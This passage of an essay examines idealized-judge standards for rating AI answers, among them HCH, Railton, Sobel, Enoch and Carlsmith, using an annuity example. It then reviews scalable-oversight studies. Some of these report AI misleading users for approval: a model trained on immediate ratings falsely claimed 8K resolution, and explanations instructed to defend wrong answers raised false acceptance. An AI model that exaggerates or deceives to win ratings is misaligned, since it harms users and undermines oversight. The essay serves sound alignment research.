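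HCH itself has no bottom level. It is a machine $J$ for which $J(q) = T(q; J)$, so it gives the answers she would give with its help. For this to work, she has to break questions into smaller ones. If she always passes her question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, every machine satisfies the equation, including one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Christiano agreed that the equation can have many solutions when the questions don't get smaller, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. One reader imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would also satisfy the equation.

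It is hard to say how capable such a process would be. A reader asked Christiano about a version with ten levels, in which each copy thinks for one day and can ask the level below ten questions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days, or three million years, of thinking. Christiano guessed that this, or at least a somewhat stronger version, might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted it, because a day isn't long enough for any one copy to become fluent in calculus.

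Christiano called HCH the best way he then knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, and added that it had "plenty of problems". But HCH describes a procedure, which many idealizations don't. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an earlier proposal for AI, aims at what a person would want if she had all the facts, time to consider every option and enough self-knowledge to catch her biases, but leaves open how to find that out.

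### Why the verdicts differ

The versions differ in whose values the judge starts from, how much it is improved and what it is asked to do.

| Judge | Starting values | Improvement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's competent judges | those of people who know both options | experience of both | judge which is better |
| Firth's ideal observer | nobody's in particular | all non-moral facts, vivid imagination, no attachments | judge whether an act is right |
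| Railton's $A^+$ | the person's own | full information and perfect reasoning about means | advise the actual person |
| Christiano's rater | the person's own | hours of thought and what the AI knows | rate the AI's answer |
| HCH | the person's own | help from copies of herself | answer the question |

HCH produces an answer of its own, so a developer would have to ask it whether the AI's answer is a good one.

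Suppose the teacher cares most about never running short, and the AI recommends the plain annuity. She has an illness that no doctor has noticed and will die at 71. By then she will have received about $74,000 for her $200,000. Railton's judge has full information about her body and would tell her not to buy. Christiano's rater has only the AI's evidence and would expect a woman of 66 to live about twenty more years, so it would approve. HCH probably would too, because the teacher can't discover the illness by consulting copies of herself.

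$$H^*_{\text{Railton}}(q, a) = 0, \qquad H^*_{\text{Christiano}}(q, a) = 1$$

For training an AI, Christiano's judge seems fairer here, because the advice was reasonable given the evidence and no better answer was available. But Railton's judge better captures what would actually have been good for her.

Starting values matter just as much. If the teacher instead cares most about her children's inheritance, Railton's judge would probably reject the plain annuity even if she were healthy. A panel of Mill's judges who had enjoyed a steady income would approve of the annuity, because they don't consider the inheritance.

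Even two versions of Railton's judge could disagree. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do this to her. It isn't clear whether she must read it to be fully informed, because reading it would add to what she knows, but she could reasonably call the result brainwashing. If the teacher's judge has to read the novel, the judge might lose interest in the teacher's children and recommend the plain annuity. If the judge can skip it, she might recommend the refund.

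The judge also becomes stranger the more it is improved. Carlsmith suspects that a being with full information would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. He imagines such a version of himself preferring a world of light bouncing between tiny machines to a world of happy puppies, for reasons it can't explain to him. A judge given only a few extra hours to think stays recognizable but keeps many of the person's mistakes.

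### Specifying "at length"

A critic of the approval-directed agent objected that someone still has to specify, or get the AI to learn, both what "considered at length" means and an accurate model of the person to start from. The critic therefore doubted that the approach was much more robust than other ways of learning what people want. A defender replied that it fails more safely, because an AI that predicts approval poorly should be less useful rather than hostile. That may be a good reason to build the agent, but it doesn't help a developer decide which answers are good.

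Christiano, too, worried that thinking for a very long time could change a person's priorities or convince them that they were living in a simulation. He preferred a few hours partly because short periods are easier to predict and leave less room for such surprises. But any fixed period is a compromise, because a few hours is too short for a teacher who needs a week to understand inflation.

He has since revised parts of the proposal. In 2014 he thought developers probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents by searching through possible systems and testing only their behavior. He later came to think that ordinary training methods could probably work. This affects how one might build the agent, but not what approval means. He also published an extended definition called strong HCH, and researchers now call the original weak HCH.

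Joe Collman argued that a judge who wants to do the most good may reward an answer to a more important question than the one asked, such as how to cure a cancer. Collman was writing about debates between AIs, but the argument also applies to HCH if the human in it is altruistic enough. The teacher's copies might then produce something far more valuable to the world instead of advice about her annuity.

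In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a reader who had sketched an idealizing process in 2012 agreed that an idealized self's approval doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but still found it a useful guide. The reader suggested improving the judge in small steps, each approved by the previous version. The early steps would fix obvious problems, such as by giving the teacher a good night's sleep and a clear table of payouts. Later steps would be harder to choose, because different improvements could change how much weight she gives to security and to providing for her children.

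## Whether an idealized judge has authority over the real asker

Suppose a developer has chosen one version of the idealized judge, and this judge rejects an answer that the teacher has accepted. Whether the rejection should count against the answer depends on how the judge's approval is related to an answer being good. Approval might only indicate that the answer is good, as a thermometer indicates a fever, or it might make the answer good, in which case the judge cannot be mistaken about whether it is good.

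If the judge's approval only indicates that an answer is good, the developer can replace the judge when it turns out to be unreliable. If the approval is what makes the answer good, the judge cannot be wrong, and the developer has to defend choosing this judge over all the others and over the teacher as she is.

Philosophers who define a person's good by her informed desires usually mean that those desires make things good for her, a view Sobel calls subjectivism. On this view, if the annuity is good for the teacher, it is good because her informed self wants it for her, not because her informed self has detected a benefit that was already there.

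### Enoch's argument

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to replace a person's actual desires with improved ones. As Sobel reports it, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Subjectivists start from the thought that a person's good must be connected to her. Railton, for example, wants it to suit or engage her. This is a thought about the person as she is, so it favors the desires she actually has.
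2. Subjectivists who let improved desires decide instead therefore need a reason for the improvement.
3. The natural reason for improving a procedure is to make it better at finding out something that doesn't depend on the procedure.
4. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they think that the desires themselves settle what is good.
5. The other reasons they might give also fail.
6. So they have no good reason to idealize, unless they give up subjectivism.

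Enoch supports the third step with the example of a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make the watch more reliable, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct, and there would be no point in charging the battery.

The fifth step covers several other reasons. One is that informed desires fit people's judgments about what is good for them much better than actual desires do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could fit those judgments equally well, so a theory needs further support. Another is that people already idealize in daily life. When they aren't sure whether they would like something, they try to imagine it more fully and trust the desire that results. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is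 an independent fact about its value, which imagining it helps them see.

Enoch concedes one exception to his argument. It doesn't apply to a subjectivist who admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers informed desires as a replacement for it. Sobel points out that Railton and several other well-known subjectivists offered their theories in this spirit, so the exception is a large one.

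On this argument, if there is a fact about which answer is best for the teacher, a developer can improve the judge to make it more accurate, just as people charge a watch so that it keeps time. But the judge then has authority only as a reliable instrument for finding that answer. If there is no such fact apart from what she wants, the developer needs another reason to put what she would want under ideal conditions ahead of what she actually wants.

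### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks there is such a reason, and illustrates it with a test of which flavor of ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case she can still taste toothpaste when she tries the first. They can do this in a double-blind test, with nobody aiming for a particular result. So they can improve the procedure without assuming that she has a favorite flavor independent of what she likes when she tastes them.

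The testers are still trying to get a fact right, but that fact is what each flavor is like for her to eat, not which is best. Sobel thinks the informed self needs information for the same reason. Someone who wants an option because of a false picture of it wants, in a sense, the option she imagines rather than the real one. If desires settle what is good for her, it is natural to give more weight to desires for the options as they really are.

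Sobel also doubts the first step of the argument. A person who would love butter pecan ice cream has a connection to it even if she has never wanted any. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd to object that the desires they would form after hearing the answer are alien to them. Enoch's alternative gives weight to every desire a person has, even those she wishes she didn't have, and that doesn't seem a better way to connect her to her good.

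The reply didn't persuade Enoch, who answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He again starts by noting that philosophers who base normative truths on people's responses rarely count every actual response.

Even if Sobel is right, his reason supports only improvements that give the judge a more accurate view of the options. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only accurate imagination. A developer who also makes the judge calmer, kinder or far more intelligent needs a separate argument for each change. The teacher's judge could probably skip the novel that turns its readers into egoists, because reading it wouldn't give the teacher a better idea of life with an annuity.

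### Facts and values in the annuity question

The judge is like the watch on the factual part of the teacher's question. Whether the payments stop at her death depends on the contract, and how much $1,232 will buy in twenty years depends on prices. Enoch doesn't object to improving a judge of such facts. But the judge doesn't determine them, so if it disagrees with the contract, the contract is right. A developer who has the contract and the mortality table doesn't need the judge for this part.

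Nobody can check a contract or a table to find out whether protecting her children's inheritance is worth $46 a month. There might be a fact about this that doesn't depend on what she wants. If there isn't, Sobel's reason applies, and the judge should at least see clearly what the $46 buys.

With the cash refund, the payments reach $200,000 after about fourteen years, when the teacher is 80. Her children receive a refund only if she dies before then, and about three in four women her age live to 80. By 80, she will have given up about $7,700 in income. If she dies at 70, her children will receive about $143,000.

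Suppose she prefers the refund because she thinks it guarantees her children an inheritance. In Sobel's terms, she really wants a better contract that the insurer isn't selling, not this one. If she learns the odds and then chooses the plain annuity, that informed choice seems to represent her better than her original preference, and this doesn't require an independent fact about how much an inheritance is worth.

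The ice-cream test works less well for the rest of her decision. She could live on $46 less for a few months to see what she would miss, but she can't try being 90, and she will be dead when her children receive the money. Sobel's account is about what options are like for the person who lives through them, and much of what the teacher wants for her children isn't part of her own experience. Two retired teachers could picture all of this equally well and still disagree about whether the refund is worth it. So an accurate view of the options gives the judge authority to correct what the teacher imagines, but it doesn't settle how much each thing should matter to her.

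### Whether the judge still speaks for the asker

The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that gaining full information could change a person too much. Norlin (1995) separates two arguments in a review of her article.

One objection to the idealized judge's authority is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. The fully informed self who advises her may need emotional capacities that she lacks. Suppose she constantly points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her adviser has to empathize with them. But if she has no empathy herself, what the adviser wants for her may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Shemmer quotes Rosati's point that such a person could say the informed self is "not really her".

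Rosati wasn't sure how much this shows. Shemmer adds that Rosati was willing to give the informed self authority as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that made the person look for better information. The teacher asked because she was worried about running short and about her children. If the judge knows more than she does but no longer shares either concern, its verdict doesn't answer her question.

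Rosati also argues that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. A person can try licorice ice cream and then peach without becoming someone else. But a life of close attention to other people and a life of deliberate insensitivity suit different kinds of people, and living either one changes what a person can appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either. Sobel made a similar point in 1994, arguing that nobody can compare all her possible first kisses from experience, because once she has had one, no later kiss can be her first. He still regards this as a serious problem for informed-desire theories, including his own.

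Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not impossible. He also thinks her arguments work only against a judge who knows everything about the options, not against one who knows everything this particular person is capable of knowing. For the teacher, that would include the payout tables and probably what can be learned from some long conversations with women of 90, but not how every possible life feels from the inside. This limit seems sensible, though a judge who keeps to it can still be wrong about things the person can't know.

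*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu's thesis on Rosati's objections, defends the full-information account. Rosati had argued that the account identifies a person with her current motives, although these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that these ideals are also among her motives. Suppose the teacher is very afraid of running short but would like to be a mother who doesn't let fear decide. Her judge should then start with both the fear and the ideal.

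This still gives the ideal some weight but leaves open how much it should have against the fear. Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person in ways that are good for her. But if her informed self's wishes define what is good for her, it is hard to call the changes good without relying on the judgment they produce. He would need some other measure of benefit, such as whether she now makes fewer factual mistakes.

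### Carlsmith's case against a single ideal

Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could pick out the right improvement. In his example, an altered version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain tells him that its world of light and tiny machines is something like happiness, although the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". It also says that choosing the happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he became that self, but this isn't enough for him to tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost its way.

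A developer could try to define the improvement without referring to anyone's attitudes, for instance as full information. Carlsmith doubts that this would give one answer. People's values depend partly on the order in which things happen to them. Someone who moves to another state with a new partner may pick up the partner's books, friends and politics. More information might not remove this effect. He also sees no reason why knowing all the facts should settle what a person should want for its own sake if knowing some of them can't.

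The developer could instead idealize the asker in whatever way her actual attitudes favor. But the asker may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to do. Telling her to settle this by her favorite method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to take a vote under the best rule. It also means she can't be wrong about the method, even though some people would choose a way of reflecting that protects their present beliefs from any contrary evidence.

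If the asker's improved attitudes determine which improvement to use, the definition becomes circular. Carlsmith points out that a process can easily lead people to approve of it. Someone whom an AI has brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could later believe that the brainwashing showed her what really matters.

A related circle can catch the judge. Suppose the developer defines a good answer as one that the judge approves, and the judge approves an answer exactly when she believes it is good. If $G(q, a)$ means that $a$ is a good answer to $q$, and the judge's beliefs are correct, then

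$$G(q, a) \iff H^*(q, a) = 1 \iff G(q, a)$$

Both values of $H^*$ fit this, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. Carlsmith notes that the problem needn't arise for attitudes such as desire. The developer should therefore ask the judge whether she wants the teacher to buy the annuity, not whether buying it is good according to the judge.

It is also hard to say when to stop improving the judge. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with every step checked by ten more copies who have also had a thousand years. He can always ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another round of checks. Nobody has to run the process, so practical limits don't settle where it should stop. If its output is supposed to define what is good, any fixed limit looks arbitrary as long as a longer process might have corrected a mistake.

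He considers two ways to live with these problems. One is to hope that different improvements lead to the same verdict if they go far enough. The other is to put up with some vagueness and rely on whatever the plausible versions agree about. For $n$ plausible versions of the judge, the share that approve of an answer is

$$S(q, a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v=1}^{n} H^*_v(q, a)$$

Suppose the AI tells the teacher to buy from an insurer that pays $70 a month less than another for the same contract, with nothing to make up for it. Almost any judge who cares about her or her children would reject this, so $S$ is close to 0 and the developer can call the answer bad without choosing between the judges. If the AI recommends the refund, some versions will approve and others won't, so $S$ might be around a half, depending on which versions the developer put on the list. Indeterminacy is therefore a much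 bigger problem for the $46 question than for the choice of insurer.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. He finds it useful to imagine a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see how different choices would turn out, but isn't much smarter than he is. He would generally listen if it told him not to do something. If it went on to build a civilization of ghosts whose values became harder to understand, he would trust them less. He thinks that it is up to him which of them to heed, and that in choosing he partly creates his values instead of discovering them.

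### Tying the judge back to the asker

Other proposals keep an idealized judge but give the actual person some control over it. Shemmer, for example, requires that the advice be something she could reasonably accept. He reaches this requirement by ruling out other readings of Railton. If the informed self simply wants the actual self to have a new desire, it wants her to change her mind without explanation. Assuming that she knows everything the informed self knows doesn't help, because it turns her into the informed self, and what is good for the two may differ. Telling her what the informed self wants is an improvement, but she still needs a good reason to go along with it.

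Some advice passes this test easily. If a man is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin, his informed self can point to evidence that it is petrol, and he already wants to stay alive. The teacher's informed self could show her the refund clause in the contract. If she has an undiagnosed illness, a medical test could confirm it, so this judge could still warn her against the annuity.

Advice based on experience usually fails to give the actual self a reason to follow it. In another of Shemmer's examples, a person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, while her informed self has also tried vanilla and prefers it. He argues that the experience caused the informed self's preference but gives the actual self no reason to share it unless vanilla offers something she already wants. Even if the informed self says that vanilla brings a delight the actual self has felt before, nobody can check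 that the two feelings are alike. The informed self's tastes may also keep changing, and its advice would change with them.

The requirement therefore rules out some advice that seems obviously good. Shemmer describes going to a new Bond film in the mood for action and hating it, when he would have had a much better evening at a drama. His informed self couldn't have justified the drama to him beforehand, because the Bond film was exactly the good action film he wanted. In a more serious case, a man hates gay people, and his informed self has lost this hatred after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. The informed self can see that the man would be happier without the hatred. But the man would conclude that his informed self had been bewitched or gone mad, so on this account the informed self can't reasonably want him to change.

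Shemmer may be too strict about experience. If the informed self had been right about the last ten films, we could reasonably trust it about the eleventh without directly comparing anyone's feelings. People rely on local residents' restaurant tips in much the same way. A teacher who has never had a guaranteed income could learn something from retirees who worried about money as she does and found that a monthly check helped. Their experience is weaker evidence than a clause in a contract, and she might differ from them, but it seems to have some value.

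Another approach gives the actual person a say in which improved self counts. Sobel describes Rosati's own "two-tier" view as relying on what a person would want under conditions that that person finds authoritative, at least when sober and aware. A 2022 paper in the journal *Synthese* similarly aims to let the actual self choose which ideal self to heed. The teacher could choose the self who has talked to women of 90 and leave out the one who has read the egoist novel. Carlsmith would let her go further and reject an ideal self even if every method of improvement led to it. When a friend was distressed that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith responded that the friend didn't have to accept that self's values.

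Letting the asker choose her ideal self removes much of the indeterminacy, because there no longer has to be one correct version. It also explains the judge's authority over her, since she granted it. But she must choose with her current knowledge and biases. If she is afraid of bad news, she may pick an ideal self who never looks at what inflation does to a fixed income. The developer could rule out such choices by requiring the ideal self to know certain facts. This is easy to defend for facts about inflation, but harder for any that might change her priorities.

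Christiano suggested improving the judge in small steps, each approved by the previous version. He had already tried to specify an idealizing process exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Christiano didn't think his version solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

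Small steps avoid the worst of the circularity because each version has to agree before the next change, whereas the brainwashed paperclip lover approves of what happened to her only afterwards. Christiano also thought an improved self would often be better than the present one at working out what to improve next, though he warned that even simple steps involve value judgments.

The steps can also add up to a change that the first version would never have accepted. Suppose the teacher gives her children's inheritance a weight of 60 out of 100, with the rest going to her own security, and each version will approve a successor whose weight differs by no more than 5. After twelve steps the weight can be 0, and the judge recommends the plain annuity even though each version approved the next.

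The developer could prevent this by also showing each later version to the teacher herself and stopping when she objects. She would then be sure that the judge still cares about her children. But she might stop at a change she would later have been glad of, and she can only judge versions she can understand.

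## What can be measured under each standard

However much authority an idealized judge's verdict would have, a developer can't ask for it, but can easily count how many real askers accept the AI's answers after an explanation. That count doesn't show how far the explanations helped people recognize good answers and how far they made people readier to agree with whatever the AI tells them, since an explanation may do either.

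### An experiment with wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, separated these effects by showing people wrong answers as often as right ones. They had the language model DeepSeek R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and four were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so someone who accepted every answer would get only half the possible bonus.

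The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the text the model produced on the way to its answer.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** a case for the answer from a model with instructions to explain why it was correct, even when it wasn't.
- **For and against:** reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

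The paper gives the precision $P$, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and the recall $R$, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. The rate of false acceptance, $F$, follows from these. Since right and wrong answers were equally common,

$$P = \frac{R}{R + F}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{R\,(1 - P)}{P}$$

For the one-sided explanation, $R = 0.750$ and $P = 0.562$, so $F = 0.750 \times 0.438 / 0.562 \approx 0.58$. The same calculation gives the values for the other conditions in the table.

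| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 57% | 8 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 67% | 17 points |
| For and against | 68% | 47% | 57% | 21 points |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 58% | 13 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 66% | 21 points |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the bare answer. A developer who counted only acceptances could miss this, because the total was 57% in both cases. The one-sided explanation would look best to that developer because it had the most acceptances, but it also had the highest rate of false acceptance.

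### Better judgment or a readier yes

The last column measures discrimination, or how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The column before it measures how ready they were to say yes. The one-sided explanation raised both. It seems to have helped people somewhat, but it also made them so much readier to agree that they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their figures, the reasoning trace has the same 21-point gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. People who saw the trace were more willing to say yes, and accepted about 8 points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. For an annuity that the teacher can't return, the arguments for and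 against look safer.

The sample is too small to estimate the size of these effects precisely. The percentages are consistent with 23 or 24 people per condition, not 25, so each rate is based on about 95 judgments. The five-point rise in false acceptance after a one-sided explanation and the six-point fall after arguments on both sides each have a margin of error of about 14 points. The 14-point rise in acceptance of right answers barely exceeds its 13-point margin. These margins are probably too narrow, because they treat several judgments by the same person as independent. The results are a reason to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, but they are weak evidence about which explanation is best.

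People's ratings of whether an explanation helped don't reliably show how well they judged the answer. When people said that the reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. By contrast, people who saw arguments for and against the answer judged better when they found the explanation helpful. The one-sided explanation got the most "helpful" ratings, although another model wrote it afterwards and it couldn't reveal how the first model had reached its answer.

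### Why the idealized judge yields no data

A developer can check predictions of acceptance against real askers' responses, but has no such check for predictions of an idealized judge's approval. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the same difficulty for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can measure whether it produced the right answer. If developers had another source of truth, they could train on it directly.

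Developers therefore use proxies, which are observable verdicts that stand in for the judge's. They can't measure how often a proxy differs from the judge, but they can compare two proxies. If both give yes-or-no verdicts and they disagree about an answer, exactly one of them matches the judge. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are their error rates, $d$ is the share of answers on which they disagree, and $b$ is the share on which both are wrong, then

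$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 = d + 2b$$

The developer can observe $d$ but not $b$, so disagreement gives only a minimum for the combined error. Perfect agreement doesn't show that the proxies are accurate, because both could be making the same mistakes.

In the annuity survey, the verdicts of at least 51 people in 100 apparently depended on the description. For any version of the judge that ignores the wording, the error rates under the two descriptions must therefore add up to at least 51%, so more than a quarter of people disagreed with the judge under at least one description. This doesn't show which description misled more people.

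Each of the common proxies copies one trait of the idealized judge.

| Proxy | Trait it stands in for | What a developer could collect for the annuity question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | knowing the facts | the contract and the payout table |
| Expert's verdict | knowing the facts and how to use them | a pension adviser's recommendation |
| Longer reflection | making no hasty mistakes | the teacher's verdict after a week |
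| Asker's later view | knowing how the choice turns out | the teacher's verdict at 80 |

### Answer keys

An answer key is the most reliable proxy where one exists. Palod and colleagues could separate right answers from wrong ones only because exam problems have keys. A key would cover only the factual part of the teacher's question.

Success on questions with answer keys may also not carry over to the questions a developer needs the judge for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists requirements for a good test question for debate, including a known true answer, a plausible false one and some facts that the person judging can check. Several of these requirements conflict, and they are harder to meet with realistic questions than with artificial ones.

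Sometimes a developer can have part of an answer key. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, using either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knows whether an employer should call a particular applicant, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. Likewise, the AI's advice to the teacher shouldn't depend on whether she mentions her children before or after her fear of running short. Such a test can detect inconsistent advice, but an AI that tells everyone "yes, all of it" would pass.

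### Expert verdicts and sandwiching

Experts can judge answers to questions that have no answer key. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), non-specialists can't reliably tell whether health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. A leading AI model used as a judge without special calibration agreed with the experts' consensus far less on every measure, and repeatedly rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap.

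In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to use experts, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the AI without the experts' help, using the method the researchers want to test. Finally, the experts grade the result, standing in for the idealized judge. Their grades indicate how close an asker with an AI's help can come to an informed verdict.

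*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of this kind, which is now mostly of historical interest. People answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialized subjects, with or without a chatbot that often made mistakes. They got 57% right on their own and 75% when they could question the chatbot. The best result for the chatbot alone was 66%, and a published estimate for experts was 90%. No experts took part, because the researchers graded the answers with a key.

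Even so, the participants were too confident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the chatbot. The researchers also combined four people's answers into a weighted vote. This vote reached the highest possible confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The researchers had left out one participant who got 84% right without help, because the design needs people who lack expertise.

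Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalyzed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. The method may have helped only because participants answered when they knew the subject and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This would combine two sources of knowledge without anyone getting better at checking the AI, and the benefit would shrink as the AI learned what the people knew.

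Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects where few of them would know anything the AI didn't. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always taking its answer. Participants who first read arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. This is consistent with what Palod and colleagues found using a different kind of question.

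Experts are imperfect judges too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked experienced tutors and other people to assess how tutors praise students, with suggestions from an AI. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions, while the others followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that in fact-checking, the AI did better than human raters where it was confident and worse elsewhere. A developer could therefore use people's verdicts on some questions and an AI's on others, but would need answer keys to find out which judge is better on which questions.

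A pension adviser might also be right about every fact and still give the inheritance less weight than the teacher does. A recent use of sandwiching raises the same problem. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users without software expertise ask an AI for a document setting out what a program should do, though they can't fully specify what they want. The paper compares the results with what expert supervision would achieve. Software experts can tell whether the requirements make sense, but the user has to tell them what the program is for.

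### Longer reflection

Giving the teacher a week to think lets her catch her mistakes while still judging by her own values. The delay helps only if she uses it to test the advice, and people who have already seen an AI's answer may not test it.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an AI's answer with its reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that could earn $15 for each right answer.

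The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds support for one of the AI's claims may become more confident in the whole answer. The freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but their results suggest that the asker should think about the question before she sees the answer as well as afterwards.

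The benefit of more time to think is also hard to evaluate on questions of value. If the teacher changes her mind about the $46 after a week, the developer can't tell which of her two verdicts is better.

### The asker's view once she knows the consequences

The teacher's later view would draw on how her choice turned out, which the idealized judge knows and she doesn't yet. Two recent studies suggest that people's immediate approval can be very different from what they think later.

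In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping advice from chatbots. They trained one model on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the customers and raters during training. The model trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

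The researchers then tested both models on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret |
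|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those couldn't have told which model was misleading people. But the outcome in this experiment was a product feature that anyone could check, so the second rating was based on something like an answer key. The participants were also shopping to meet requirements that the researchers had given them.

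Hindsight helps because it takes the AI's description out of the rating. Let $u(s)$ be how good the teacher finds outcome $s$, let $b_e(s)$ be the probability she gives it after explanation $e$, and let $p(s)$ be its probability in a simulation that ignores $e$. Given what she decides to do, her expected ratings are

$$\text{immediate} = \sum_s b_e(s)\,u(s), \qquad \text{with hindsight} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s)$$

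Suppose she cares most about her children's inheritance and rates an outcome 1 if the annuity leaves them something and −1 if it leaves them nothing. After a vague account of the plain annuity, she believes there is an 80% chance that it will leave them something, so her immediate rating is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. In the simulation her children always receive nothing, so her rating with hindsight is −1. An AI can raise her immediate rating by making her more optimistic, but this doesn't raise her rating with hindsight. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation comes from the AI's own model of the world and contains mistakes, provided the mistakes don't depend on what the AI told the user. Hindsight therefore removes a reason to mislead, but mistakes in the simulation still affect the ratings.

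Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar gap in real conversations with Claude. They used an AI to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed value judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

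In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. Their ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of those users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

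The low ratings are not very surprising, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. The high ratings for false beliefs matter more for a developer who wants to rely on hindsight, because people can correct an earlier approval only if they find out that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and they didn't know how users would have rated a better reply. Their results therefore don't show that users preferred the risky replies because of the risk.

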